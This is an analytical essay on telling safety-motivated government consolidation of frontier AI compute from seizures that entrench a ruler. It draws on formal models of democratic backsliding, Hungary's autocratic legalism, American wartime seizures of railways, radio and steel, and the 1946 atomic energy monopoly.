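# Telling safety-motivated consolidation of frontier AI compute from seizures that entrench a ruler

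## What separates a protective takeover from an entrenching one

The most capable artificial intelligence systems run on large clusters of specialised chips, most of which belong to a handful of companies. Governments and researchers have proposed putting these chips, and the models trained on them, under a single authority, usually in the name of safety or national security. Such a takeover is protective if it reduces the danger from the technology and leaves voters, courts and rival parties as able to remove the government as before, and entrenching if it makes the government harder to remove. The two can look alike on the day of the takeover, because a ruler who wants to stay in office can sign the same order and give the same speech as one motivated by safety.

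Consolidation means bringing chips, models or AI companies under one authority, by ownership, order or contract. Entrenchment means making it hard for elections, courts or rivals to remove those in power. An entrenching seizure is a consolidation that has this effect, whatever its stated purpose.

### What a government would be taking

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips, lists compute, or computing capacity, as a critical input to developing, training and deploying AI systems in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Frontier compute means the large clusters of chips that developers need to train and run the most capable models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data. Once training ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They are stored as a very large file that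 anyone with access can copy, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

Frontier compute is much harder to hide than model weights, which can fit on a few disks. A training run spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so builders pack the chips close together, on sites with enormous supplies of electricity. Few firms can pay for this. Annual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that wanted control of most of this compute would therefore have only a few owners to deal with. These owners don't necessarily use all their chips themselves. Google, for example, divides its chips between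 its own AI laboratory, its other businesses and outside cloud customers. The leading AI developers do not yet use most of the world's compute, though their share may grow much larger within a few years.

A government could take control of frontier AI compute in four ways. It could own the chips and model weights, through purchase or confiscation. It could leave them in private hands but direct their use, for instance by ordering a company to put government work first. It could restrict access by deciding who may buy chips, rent them or query a model. Or it could shut down a model or a data centre. Restriction and shutdown don't require nationalisation and attract less attention, but either can deprive a competitor, a newspaper or a university of tools that the government's friends still have.

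### The same act and the same stated reason

Observers learn little about a government's motives from hearing it cite a danger to justify a takeover. Suppose a government learns that a laboratory has built a model that could help people make weapons. A government concerned with safety would send officials to secure the weights and the cluster, and would cite the danger. A ruler who wanted the model for his own use would do the same, and the danger may well be real in both cases.

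Governments lifted most COVID-19 restrictions once the emergency had passed, but the regimes in Morocco and Egypt used their emergency limits on public gatherings to curb dissent, according to *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis* (Jelnov and Senkov, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, describes people who work to defend democracy as well prepared for violent takeovers and open transgressions, but much less prepared for threats that arrive through apparently legal channels, where they often disagree about whether there is a threat at all. Misjudging such a case may be unusually harmful when it involves AI, since exclusive access to advanced systems could itself help a small group seize power, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues.

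### Five tests that use public facts

Outsiders cannot see intentions, so each of the five tests is a question they can answer by checking orders, statutes, court records, appointments and who still has access to what.

| Test | Question | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Does the measure reach every holder of comparable compute or models, including the ruler's allies? | A published technical criterion selects the firms, and friendly firms fall under it | The measure hits critics or rivals and spares comparable allies |
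| Due process | Can the owner learn the reasons, contest them before an independent court and receive payment for what the state takes? | A court can reverse the measure and set compensation | The reasons stay secret, or the only appeal is to the government itself |
| Time limit | Does the power end on a set date unless a body outside the executive renews it? | The law has such a sunset clause and a plan for returning chips and weights | There is no date, or those who hold the power can extend it |
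| Rival oversight | Can people whom those in control did not choose and cannot dismiss inspect the work and report on it? | Opposition legislators, courts or other states have access to sites and records | The inspectors owe their posts to the people they inspect |
| Survival of opposition and academic access | Can opposition parties, critical media and universities still operate, and still get compute and models on ordinary terms? | Critics keep working at their former scale, with access on published terms | Critics lose access, or keep only a token amount |

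An order that names a single company can still be protective if only that company has built the dangerous system. The warning sign is that the government left similar firms alone. A real emergency can justify acting before a hearing, provided the court can still undo the act when it hears the case. Time limits work less well for model weights than for chips, because a government can return the weights and keep a copy. Outsiders would struggle to prove that it had not, so an end date for weights does little without an inspector.

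Academic access, like political opposition, supplies people who can contradict the government. Researchers with no models and no chips cannot check an official claim about how dangerous a model is. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of formal models, describes one by Gratton and Lee in which voters face occasional security shocks that only an authoritarian leader can handle, but cannot be sure whether a shock has occurred. Once in office, the authoritarian censors that information so that voters go on believing they need him. When shocks are moderately likely, his rule can outlast its usefulness, possibly forever. A body that controlled all frontier compute would be in a similar position if it also controlled the evidence about what frontier models can do.

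### Why accepting a constraint is evidence

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because someone with the opposite intent would lose too much by copying it. One example is accepting an auditor who is appointed by the opposition, cannot be dismissed by the government, and may see what the seized machines are running. A government that only wants to keep dangerous models out of circulation would face delay, paperwork and some risk of leaks. A ruler who plans to use the machines against his rivals would have far more to lose, because the auditor could expose the plan, so he would probably refuse more often.

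Bayes' rule turns that difference into a probability. The odds that a government is an entrencher, after some piece of evidence, are

odds before × P(evidence | entrencher) / P(evidence | safety-minded),

where P(evidence | entrencher) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the government is in fact an entrencher. The numbers that follow are invented. Imagine 1,000 governments that take over frontier compute, of which 300 are entrenchers, so that the prior probability of entrenchment is 30%. Entrenchers accept the auditor 10% of the time and safety-minded governments 70% of the time. Then 30 entrenchers and 490 safety-minded governments accept. Among the 520 that accept, the share of entrenchers is 30/520, or about 6%. Among the 480 that refuse, 270 are entrenchers, or about 56%. A speech about safety, which all 1,000 would give, leaves the figure at 30%.

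Acceptance changes the odds by a factor of seven and refusal by only a factor of three, because honest governments sometimes refuse too, for secrecy or speed. A refusal is therefore grounds for suspicion but well short of proof. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only 10% of entrenchers accept. If a ruler can later cut the auditor's funding or replace him, he gives up little by accepting, and more entrenchers will accept. If 50% of them do, an acceptance lowers the probability of entrenchment only to about 23%.

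Related tests tend to be passed or failed together, so multiplying the results of all five as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. A ruler who has decided to look respectable will accept an auditor and a fixed end date for the same reason, and a legislature strong enough to insist on one can usually insist on the other. Suppose the end date had the same invented acceptance rates as the auditor. If the two tests were independent, accepting both would bring the probability of entrenchment below 1%, and refusing both would raise it to 79%. If every government gave the same answer to both, the second answer would add nothing and the figures would stay at 6% and 56%. The correct multiplier for a second test compares how often each kind of government passes it *given* its result on the first, and there are far too few seizures of AI companies to estimate that. An observer can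 still prefer results that depend on different institutions, such as an independent court's ruling and the terms on which a university still rents chips, which overlap less than two clauses of one statute.

### When citizens cannot tell reform from a power grab

The arithmetic above took the entrencher's behaviour as given, but in practice he chooses it with his audience in mind. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government that proposes a reform which might later let it act against the rule of law. Citizens must decide whether to replace the government without knowing what it intends. Grillo and colleagues describe how the model works, based on a 2021 version.

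The incumbent is one of two types, and only he knows which. With probability α he is a closet autocrat, who values additional power for its own sake. Otherwise he is an ideologue, who wants the power only to enact an extreme policy. He chooses the size of an institutional reform, ρ, between 0 and 1, which lets him set policy anywhere from 0 to ρ. Both types want policy at 1, so both set it at ρ. Citizens have an ideal policy β, between 0 and 1. They lose the square of the distance between actual policy and β, plus a further ρ² if they keep an incumbent who is a closet autocrat. If they dismiss him, a challenger returns policy to 0.

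When the reform itself gives no clue to his type, keeping the incumbent costs citizens (ρ − β)² + αρ² on average, and dismissing him costs β². Comparing the two, they keep him as long as

ρ ≤ 2β / (1 + α).

Citizens accept a larger reform when they want more change (a higher β) and a smaller one when they think closet autocrats are more common (a higher α). If β = 0.4 and α = 0.3, which are again invented values, they accept a reform of up to about 0.62. They would accept up to 0.8 from an incumbent they knew to be an ideologue, but only up to 0.4 from one they knew to be a closet autocrat. In one equilibrium of the model, both types propose the largest reform that citizens will accept. Citizens then can't tell from the proposal which type the incumbent is, so they keep some closet autocrats whom they would have removed had they known.

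In this model, backsliding can happen even though every citizen dislikes autocracy. A survey experiment that Chiopris and colleagues ran in Poland supported the model's implications. The role of β is troubling for AI because a public badly frightened of the technology wants a large change in policy, and by this logic it will grant sweeping control even to a ruler it partly distrusts.

Citizens can do better by enforcing a limit on reform that separates the two types of incumbent. But as Grillo and colleagues point out, the limit also stops an honest incumbent from adopting the policy that voters prefer. The five tests have the same drawback, since some governments that fail them will have been trying to do something useful quickly. The model also assumes that citizens see exactly how large the reform is and can undo its effects by voting, neither of which is safe to assume about a secret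 programme inside a data centre.

Jelnov and Senkov's model is closer to the compute case because it includes a danger that may or may not be real. The ruler is benevolent or dictatorial, and the world is safe or in crisis. The ruler and the opposition know whether there is a crisis, but the ordinary citizen does not. A restrictive policy suits a crisis, but under a dictatorial ruler it also leads to autocracy unless the opposition calls a protest and the citizen joins. An opposition that acts in good faith has something to lose by protesting. So if the citizen thinks dictators are fairly unlikely and is sure of the opposition's good faith, a call to protest reveals a dictator and the citizen joins. Fear of this restrains even a dictatorial ruler. If the opposition might instead be radical and protest against any restriction, the citizen can no longer treat a protest as proof and stays home,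 which leaves a dictatorial ruler free to act. The result reverses when the citizen already thinks dictatorship is likely. The citizen then joins any protest, so an opposition that is probably radical deters the ruler from imposing the restriction.

If rival overseers, such as opposition legislators, would condemn every government takeover of AI, their condemnation of a particular one provides no new information, for the same reason that a safety speech provides none. Giving them access to the site is still useful, because documents and logs can persuade people who do not trust the legislators presenting them.

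### Entrenchment by lawful means

Both models treat the takeover as a single choice, but legal scholars who study elected rulers find many small measures, each of them lawful. *Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) applies its title phrase, which Javier Corrales first used for Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, to leaders who win an election and then use their mandate, together with constitutional and legal change, to dismantle the checks on them. The first sign to look for is a sustained attack on the institutions meant to restrain the leader. Even such an attack can be hard to recognize. The governments of Turkey and then Hungary each added judges to the constitutional court while also giving it many more cases to hear, and critics could not tell whether the court was being packed or getting the staff it needed.

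*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) covers similar ground more broadly. The term means turning legal mechanisms found in respectable democracies to anti-democratic ends. For example, a government sues journalists for libel where an older dictatorship would have jailed them, or passes a surveillance law against terrorism and then uses it to blackmail opponents. It can defend such laws by pointing to a democracy with a similar rule. Russian officials, for instance, can answer critics of their criminal defamation law by citing Canada, Italy and the United States.

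In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism*, Scheppele (2013) warns of Viktor Orbán's Hungary: "No one part is objectionable; the horror emerges from the combinations." For example, a budget council that Orbán's party had filled with loyalists could veto any budget that added to the national debt, with no deadline for doing so. The constitution required parliament to pass a budget by 31 March. If parliament missed the date, the president, another loyalist, could dissolve it and call new elections. Each rule looks prudent on its own, but together they would have let the party's appointees bring down a newly elected opposition government in its first year.

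Rules for compute could combine in the same way. A government might license large clusters, security-vet the people who run them, require cloud companies to report their biggest customers, and decide who gets chips in a shortage. Each measure has a decent safety argument. But a minister who controlled all four could deny compute to an opposition party's technical staff or a troublesome university laboratory without ever issuing a ban. *Autocratic Legalism* describes this kind of pressure, in which rulers punish opponents through economic measures that look like bad luck in the market.

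The five tests form a checklist, and both scholars think checklists are part of the problem. Varol argues that standard democracy checklists catch open repression, miss subtler changes, and have given cover to rulers who learned what was on them. Hungary would have passed a careless version of the oversight test. Orbán's government "strengthened" the ombudsman, the audit office and the election commission, gave their heads longer terms, and filled the posts with its own people. That is why the test covers who chose the overseers and who can dismiss them, as well as whether an oversight office exists. The fifth test has a similar weakness. The new autocrats tolerate a few small newspapers, some weak parties and perhaps a few visible dissidents, so the survival of opposition proves little. An observer has to ask whether critics can still work at a scale that could hurt the government.

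Tighter wording does not fully answer the objection. A ruler can study these tests too, and a takeover may pass each one while its parts combine into a trap like the Hungarian budget rules. Evaluators have to read the tests together and check who holds each power and what one person could do with several of them at once.

### Motive and effect

A government with sincere safety motives can also entrench itself. Grillo and colleagues classify democratic backsliding by the tools leaders use and the outcomes they can reach, and leave motive aside, partly because a leader who cares only about policy may still rig an election to protect it. In the case of AI, a minister who honestly believes that the opposition would release dangerous models has a safety reason for keeping the opposition out of office.

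Powers also outlast the people who take them. In a model by Howell and Wolton, which the same survey covers, a formal enlargement of the leader's authority is permanent and passes to whoever wins the next election. Voters who fear what the challenger would do with it may then rally to the incumbent, which helps him even if he enlarged the office for other reasons. In a later model by Howell and colleagues, judges who could block an extension of executive power allow it because they might want it used in some future emergency, and each extension becomes the starting point for the next. If well-meaning people gave an agency control of all frontier compute with no end date, a less scrupulous successor would inherit a useful tool. The rulers in *Autocratic Legalism* mostly repurpose the institutions they inherit rather than abolish them.

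The tests must therefore judge the structure of a takeover as well as the intent behind it. A government that volunteers for a hostile auditor gives evidence about its motives. If a court or a rival legislature forces it to accept the auditor, its acceptance is almost no evidence of motive, but the auditor still restrains it. Unless someone removes it, that constraint also remains after a change of government, when evidence about the previous government's intent no longer applies.

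Judging a takeover by its effect alone would be simpler but too slow. Varol measures anti-democratic ends by the erosion of alternation, the transfer of power between parties, and concedes that this is an imperfect sign, because a party may stay in office when voters are content, and Iran has had frequent turnover without being a democracy. By the time an observer could be confident that alternation had stopped, whoever controlled the compute would have had it for several elections. Structure can be examined on the first day, but it also has to be checked for durability, as Hungary again shows. A single two-thirds vote of one parliamentary chamber could amend any part of Hungary's constitution, which was no great danger until 2010, when Orbán's party won 68% of the seats with 53% of the vote.

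## American seizures that ended: railways, radio and steel

The kinds of checks that failed in Hungary worked in three American takeovers, though the end dates in the rules contributed little. During the First World War, Woodrow Wilson's government took over most of the country's railways and took over or closed most private radio stations. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman took over most of the steel mills. Both presidents cited national security. Private owners had all three industries back within three years, except for some coastal radio stations that the Navy had bought.

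### Railways, 1917 to 1920

Wilson took over the railways under a 1916 statute that allowed the president to seize transport systems in wartime. By the end of 1917, the railways could no longer carry the traffic of a war economy. Wilson announced the takeover on 26 December, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*, and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo was also his son-in-law, and an observer who knew only that might have expected the takeover to entrench Wilson.

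Three months later, U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms in the Federal Control Act. For each year of federal control, a railway could receive up to its average annual operating income over the three years to 30 June 1917. Suppose a railway had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years. The government could agree to pay it up to $10 million a year. If they agreed on the full $10 million, the government would keep the extra $3 million in a year when the line made $13 million, and would still owe $10 million in a year when it made only $6 million.

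The formula protected shareholders' income. Because it based payment on past earnings, it also prevented McAdoo from ruining an uncooperative owner by sending the railway's traffic over another company's line. The president still kept some discretion. He could agree to different terms with a railway whose recent earnings were abnormal, and owners needed his approval to issue bonds or pay more than their usual dividend.

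An owner who disliked the government's offer could take the claim to three referees chosen by the Interstate Commerce Commission, the existing railway regulator, and then to the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government. Congress also required the government to return the property in about the same condition as when it was taken. It brought independent railways into the scheme through a general rule covering any line that competed or connected with a seized one, except electric lines that mainly served city and suburban passengers.

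Supervision of daily operations was weaker. The president could set fares and freight rates that took effect before the Commission ruled on them, and the Commission could only hear complaints afterwards. Congress supervised the money more closely, and required a detailed annual report on how the president used the $500 million fund it had provided.

The Act allowed federal control of the railways for up to 21 months after the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty. Financial History (2024), a magazine, omits the proclamation and describes the Act as committing the government to return the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not proclaim a peace treaty with Germany until November 1921. Read literally, the Act would have allowed federal control until August 1923.

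The government returned the railways well before that, after a debate in Washington about keeping them longer. According to Financial History, most managers, shippers and labour leaders had been willing to adapt to federal control until the armistice of November 1918. Control had also produced savings that did not depend on the war, such as those from replacing 564 separate ticket offices with 101 shared ones. In December 1918 McAdoo asked Congress to extend control to the start of 1924. He argued that 21 months was too short for a fair peacetime trial, and that a longer period would keep the question out of the 1920 election. The railway unions went further and backed the Plumb Plan, named after their lawyer Glenn Plumb, under which the government would buy the lines and give employees a share in running them.

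Congress adopted neither proposal. In December 1919 Wilson set 1 March 1920 as the date for returning the railways to their owners, and Congress settled the terms in the Transportation Act of 1920.

McAdoo's request shows how the justification for a takeover can change, which matters when a government defends a takeover of AI. The government had taken the railways for security, and McAdoo now wanted to keep them for efficiency. He may well have been right about efficiency. But he couldn't treat the wartime scheme as a decision already made, because Congress had declared the 1918 Act to be emergency legislation that settled nothing about future ownership. He had to ask for a new law just after Wilson's party had lost its majority in both houses.

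### Radio, 1917 to 1920

Radio in 1917 was mostly Morse code, sent between ships and shore, across oceans, and between amateurs' homes. The Navy already wanted to control it before the United States entered the war. In December 1916 the Navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no new ones, as Howeth (1963) recounts in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*.

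The case for a monopoly rested partly on the fact that transmitters interfered with one another. Daniels believed that nobody could use the air reliably unless somebody controlled it. Daniels (1917) wrote that "Control, to be effective, must be absolute" in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, a letter he drafted a week before the United States entered the war and marked "Do not send". He also feared powerful stations under foreign influence. That fear had some basis, since the only important American operating company, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of a British firm.

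Daniels gained control during the war without needing a new law. A 1912 statute let the president close radio stations or take them over in war or public peril, with just compensation. Under this law, the Navy ran 59 commercial stations from April 1917. Amateurs had to dismantle their stations. Private citizens could not lawfully own even a working receiver, according to *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*, an account by ARRL, the amateurs' national association.

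Citing wartime necessity, the Navy then bought the stations of the Federal Telegraph Company and American Marconi's coastal stations. Owning them meant that its control would not lapse when the war ended, as its power to operate other companies' stations would. At hearings after the armistice, Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused Daniels of spending public money on a purchase that the committee had refused to support.

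Two weeks after the armistice, the administration had a bill to take permanent control of radio by buying all shore stations. *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*, a newspaper report of 25 November 1918, gives the Navy's reasons as carrying out international agreements and protecting messages to the fleet from interference. Neither reason depended on the war, which makes radio the closest of the three cases to frontier compute. A railway emergency ends when the traffic clears, but interference and foreign ownership were as troublesome in 1919 as in 1917. A government that takes over AI models because they are dangerous will probably find them just as dangerous once the immediate crisis has passed, so a time limit tied to the end of the danger would do little to limit its control.

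American Marconi led the opposition to the bill, partly out of self-interest. It had been unable to show that Americans owned most of its stock, and a Navy monopoly would have ended much of its business. Its objections were still serious. When the first version of the bill appeared in 1916, its general manager, E. J. Nally, complained that the government would set private companies' rates while competing with them at its own rates. A government that licensed AI laboratories while running one itself would have the same conflict of interest. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard, president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, warned that peacetime regulation could degenerate into confiscation and slow invention.

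Radio amateurs were divided. Their largest association had surprised other amateurs by supporting the 1917 bill, and after the war the Navy offered an amendment that satisfied many of them. The House merchant marine committee still voted unanimously on 16 January 1919 to shelve the bill.

Howeth attributes the proposal's defeat partly to the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans, who favoured private industry, won both houses. But the catalogue record of the hearings, the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918), places them in the last session of the old Congress, before the new members took their seats. The committee's chairman, Joshua Alexander, had introduced the original bill. The election may have persuaded members that the proposal had no future, but Daniels's own party joined in rejecting it.

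Daniels tried again in July 1919 and was still arguing for exclusive control in his report for 1920. Other Navy officials had already switched to supporting a strong American-owned company, which would deal with the British problem without a government monopoly. Wilson approved the return of the commercial stations on 1 March 1920, the same day as the railways.

The Navy still had the stations it had bought. In June 1920 Congress allowed naval stations to carry private messages in places without adequate commercial service. The power was small and useful to shipping. Congress first granted it for two years, but extended it twice and made it permanent in 1927.

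Amateurs and colleges had to wait as well. The Navy Department (1919) lifted restrictions on most receiving stations from 15 April 1919, including technical and experimental ones at schools and colleges, but kept the ban on transmitting. QST (1919), the amateurs' magazine, passed on the Navy's assurance that this ban would end once the president declared peace. The Navy conceded almost nothing by promising this, because its wartime power would have lapsed then anyway.

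The election had a clearer effect on the amateur radio ban than on the monopoly bill. William Greene, who chaired the merchant marine committee in the new Congress, introduced a resolution asking the Navy to explain its delay in lifting the ban. When he received no reply, he introduced another directing the Navy to lift it. The amateurs credited him with their return, according to *Liberty*, a history by an amateur operator. United States Early Radio History dates the end of the transmitting ban to 1 October 1919, almost eleven months after the armistice.

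### Steel, 1952

Truman acted without a statute. In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract, and Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board. The union accepted the board's recommendations, but the companies rejected them, and the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to start, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills. The order appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman's reasons were that American troops were fighting in Korea, and that their weapons and the atomic energy programme needed steel.

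Sawyer kept the companies' presidents on as managers. The order had no end date and let Sawyer decide when national defence no longer required government possession of each mill, at which point he was to return it. It also let him set wages and conditions, the subject of the dispute. Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and promised to respect its wishes. The three justices who later dissented treated this promise as evidence that Truman had claimed no dictatorial power. But Congress took no action, and the promise was weak because it let Truman keep the mills in that case.

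On 30 April a district court barred Sawyer from continuing the seizure, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 May and ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Truman returned the mills at once. The strike he had been trying to prevent then began and lasted more than seven weeks.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court held that Truman's seizure order made law, which only Congress may do. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to prevent strikes and had refused. It had provided other tools, including a court-ordered pause of up to 80 days in a strike. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for defence, also let the government take property, but the government's lawyers called that process too slow for the crisis.

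The Court also rejected the argument that the companies could claim money later. Earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for property that officials seized unlawfully. An owner might therefore recover less after an illegal seizure than after a legal one, which made a quick order to stop the seizure more valuable than a later claim for damages.

### Jackson's three categories

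Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, and later courts have relied on his separate opinion more than on Black's. Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject.

1. When Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate. One of Jackson's examples was a 1936 case about President Franklin Roosevelt's ban on certain arms sales, which rested on a resolution of Congress. Wilson's control of the railways fits here too.
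2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory. Jackson's example was Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a judge review their detention. The Constitution does not specify who may suspend it, and Congress later ratified what Lincoln had done.
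3. When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its lowest. Jackson's example was Roosevelt's attempt to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which the Supreme Court held in 1935 that Congress could forbid. He put the steel seizure here as well, because Congress had laid down procedures for taking over or protecting production and Truman had used none of them.

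The Supreme Court overturned the 1935 decision in June 2026, giving presidents the power to dismiss members of agencies that Congress had meant as a check on them, as reported in NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). This would weaken a law for taking over AI compute modelled on the Federal Control Act. In 1918 the Interstate Commerce Commission chose the referees, and the law protected its members from dismissal without cause. A modern commission with the same job would fail the test of rival oversight if the president could dismiss its members at will.

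The steel ruling may also be a less reliable barrier than the 6 to 3 vote suggests. Justice Tom Clark joined the majority only because Congress had prescribed procedures that Truman ignored. Without them, he wrote, the president's power would depend on how grave the emergency was. Justice Harold Burton left open what a president might do about an imminent attack. So five of the nine justices, including the three dissenters, did not rule out a seizure without a statute in a worse emergency. If Congress had passed no law on taking over AI data centres, and officials were describing a particular model as an imminent threat, the president's lawyers would quote Clark's opinion to defend a seizure.

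Jackson pointed to Germany between the wars, where the president could suspend individual rights in an emergency without parliament's agreement. Governments used the power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that nobody ever lifted. British ministers also held sweeping powers in both world wars, but Parliament supervised the ministers and could dismiss them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. He did not think courts alone could supply that control, and he warned that Congress would lose its power if it failed to act in time.

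### How the seizures do on the five tests

| Test | Railways | Radio | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Passes: a general rule brought in competing and connecting lines | Passes: the ban and the takeover covered private stations generally | Mostly passes: the order covered most of the industry, but put the burden on owners and not on the union |
| Due process | Passes: referees, then the Court of Claims | Mixed: the law promised compensation, but the Navy would not explain why it was prolonging the amateur ban | The order offered no hearing or compensation, but a court reversed it |
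| Time limit | Weak: the deadline depended on a treaty | Weak: wartime control would lapse, but the Navy bought stations | Fails: the commerce secretary decided when to stop |
| Rival oversight | Passes, with limited control over rates | Passes: a congressional committee refused a permanent monopoly | Passes: the courts were independent and quick |
| Opposition and academic access | Passes | Opposition survived, but college stations lost access during the war | Passes |

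Truman's order was the worst drafted of the three, and the seizure it began was the quickest to end. Someone who judged the order only by its text on 8 April would have been alarmed and would have overlooked the courts, which ended the seizure. The Federal Control Act was better drafted, but its deadline was not what returned the railways to their owners. In all three cases, institutions that existed before the seizure did more to end it than safeguards written for it.

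Elections are further evidence that these takeovers did not entrench anyone. Wilson's party lost both houses of Congress while his government was running the railways and the radio stations. Ten days before he seized the mills, Truman had announced that he would not run again.

### Owners who were not rivals

The owners had many quarrels with the government, but none was competing with the president for office or leading an opposition party, and crippling them would have done little to keep a president in power. The three cases therefore provide little evidence of how American institutions would respond to a takeover aimed at political opponents.

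Of the three seizures, steel comes nearest to one that entrenches a ruler, because it could look as if Truman was favouring a political ally. He could have sought the 80-day pause under a law that unions disliked and that Congress had passed over his veto. Instead he chose the measure that fell on the owners. However, the dissenting justices pointed out that the union had already put off its strike for 99 days at the government's request.

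The seized assets also had limited political use. A government could use the railways to make life difficult for its critics, but it could not use a steel mill to watch them or to replace officials who refused an order. Frontier compute might allow both, so a ruler would have a stronger reason to keep it. Courts would also have less time to prevent lasting harm, because a government could copy model weights before handing them back, whereas Sawyer could hand back a working mill after 55 days.

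Had Daniels's bill passed, the Navy would have owned the country's shore stations just as radio was becoming a way to reach voters at home. Regular commercial broadcasting began in the United States in November 1920, less than two years after the committee shelved the bill. The 1918 debate was mostly about ships, foreign companies and interference, and a committee judging the bill on those grounds had little reason to ask how it might affect elections.

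## The American atomic monopoly, 1946 to 1954

In 1919 a House committee refused to give the Navy a peacetime monopoly on radio. Twenty-seven years later, U.S. Congress (1946) created a peacetime monopoly on atomic energy in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. People who call for an AI Manhattan Project often cite this monopoly, because a democracy took sole control of a dangerous technology and went on holding free elections. When the Second World War ended, the Army still held the laboratories, factories and secrets of the original Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, and Congress had to decide who would control them.

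### Two bills for one monopoly

Congress considered two bills that would each have put the country's fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can fuel a bomb) and the plants that made it under one federal commission. The bills had different safeguards, so the fight was mostly about those.

War Department lawyers drafted the first bill before the war ended. According to the 1945 minutes of the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic policy, an early draft reserved four of the commission's nine seats for Army and Navy officers. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of the country's wartime research, wanted only civilians. The committee preferred to pay commissioners by the day because it thought salaries would expose them to political pressure. These part-time commissioners would have left daily control to a full-time administrator and deputy,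 and the bill allowed officers to hold both posts.

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill in October 1945 with Truman's support. May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, at first allowed one day of hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (2021) recounts that scientists who had worked on the bomb came to Washington to protest. A petition from Chicago and Oak Ridge warned that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its security rules could hide whatever a critic wanted to examine. The scientists also objected to the penalties for security violations, which were ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

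The White House had a different objection to the bill, which severely limited the president's power to dismiss the administrator or the commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of how Congress oversaw atomic energy. Truman privately withdrew his support. The museum gives more credit to the scientists' campaign, and both probably mattered.

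The bill's protection from dismissal does not meet the test of rival oversight, because it covered the people who would run the monopoly rather than those who would inspect it. If nobody can inspect the operators, preventing the president from dismissing them makes them more dangerous.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the second bill in December 1945, after his special committee had held its own hearings. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, opposed it. Atomic Archive lists his objections as weak security, too small a military role, civilian custody of the weapons and a requirement that commissioners work full time, which he thought would put off eminent candidates.

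| Safeguard | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Part-time commissioners, full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners, confirmed by the Senate |
| Military role | Officers could be administrator and deputy | Civilian commissioners | Civilian commissioners, with a military liaison committee |
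| Dismissal by the president | Severely limited | Allowed | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Supervision in Congress | Existing committees | A new joint committee | A joint committee of 18, with a limit on each party's seats |
| Basic research | Commission could keep it secret | Free to publish | Secret if it fell within a broad legal definition |

The scientists won most of the argument about who would control the commission. The House wanted one military member but gave way in negotiations with the Senate, *Time* reported in 1946. On secrecy, the scientists lost much of the argument. McMahon's first draft left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that legislators struggled to draw a line between the two, and that news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for control.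 Congress changed the title of the information section from "Dissemination" to "Control", according to the Energy Department's *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996).

The final penalties were harsher than those that had alarmed the scientists. Someone who passed on atomic secrets to help a foreign nation faced up to 20 years in prison. If the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. In *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied for civilian control, told The Harvard Crimson, "The bill is terrible but not as bad as it might have been."

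### Ownership of material and control of information

Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the United States, including any that private researchers later produced. Congress also banned private ownership of production plants, except for research facilities that the commission judged too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private owners could keep ores such as uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer ore once it had been mined.

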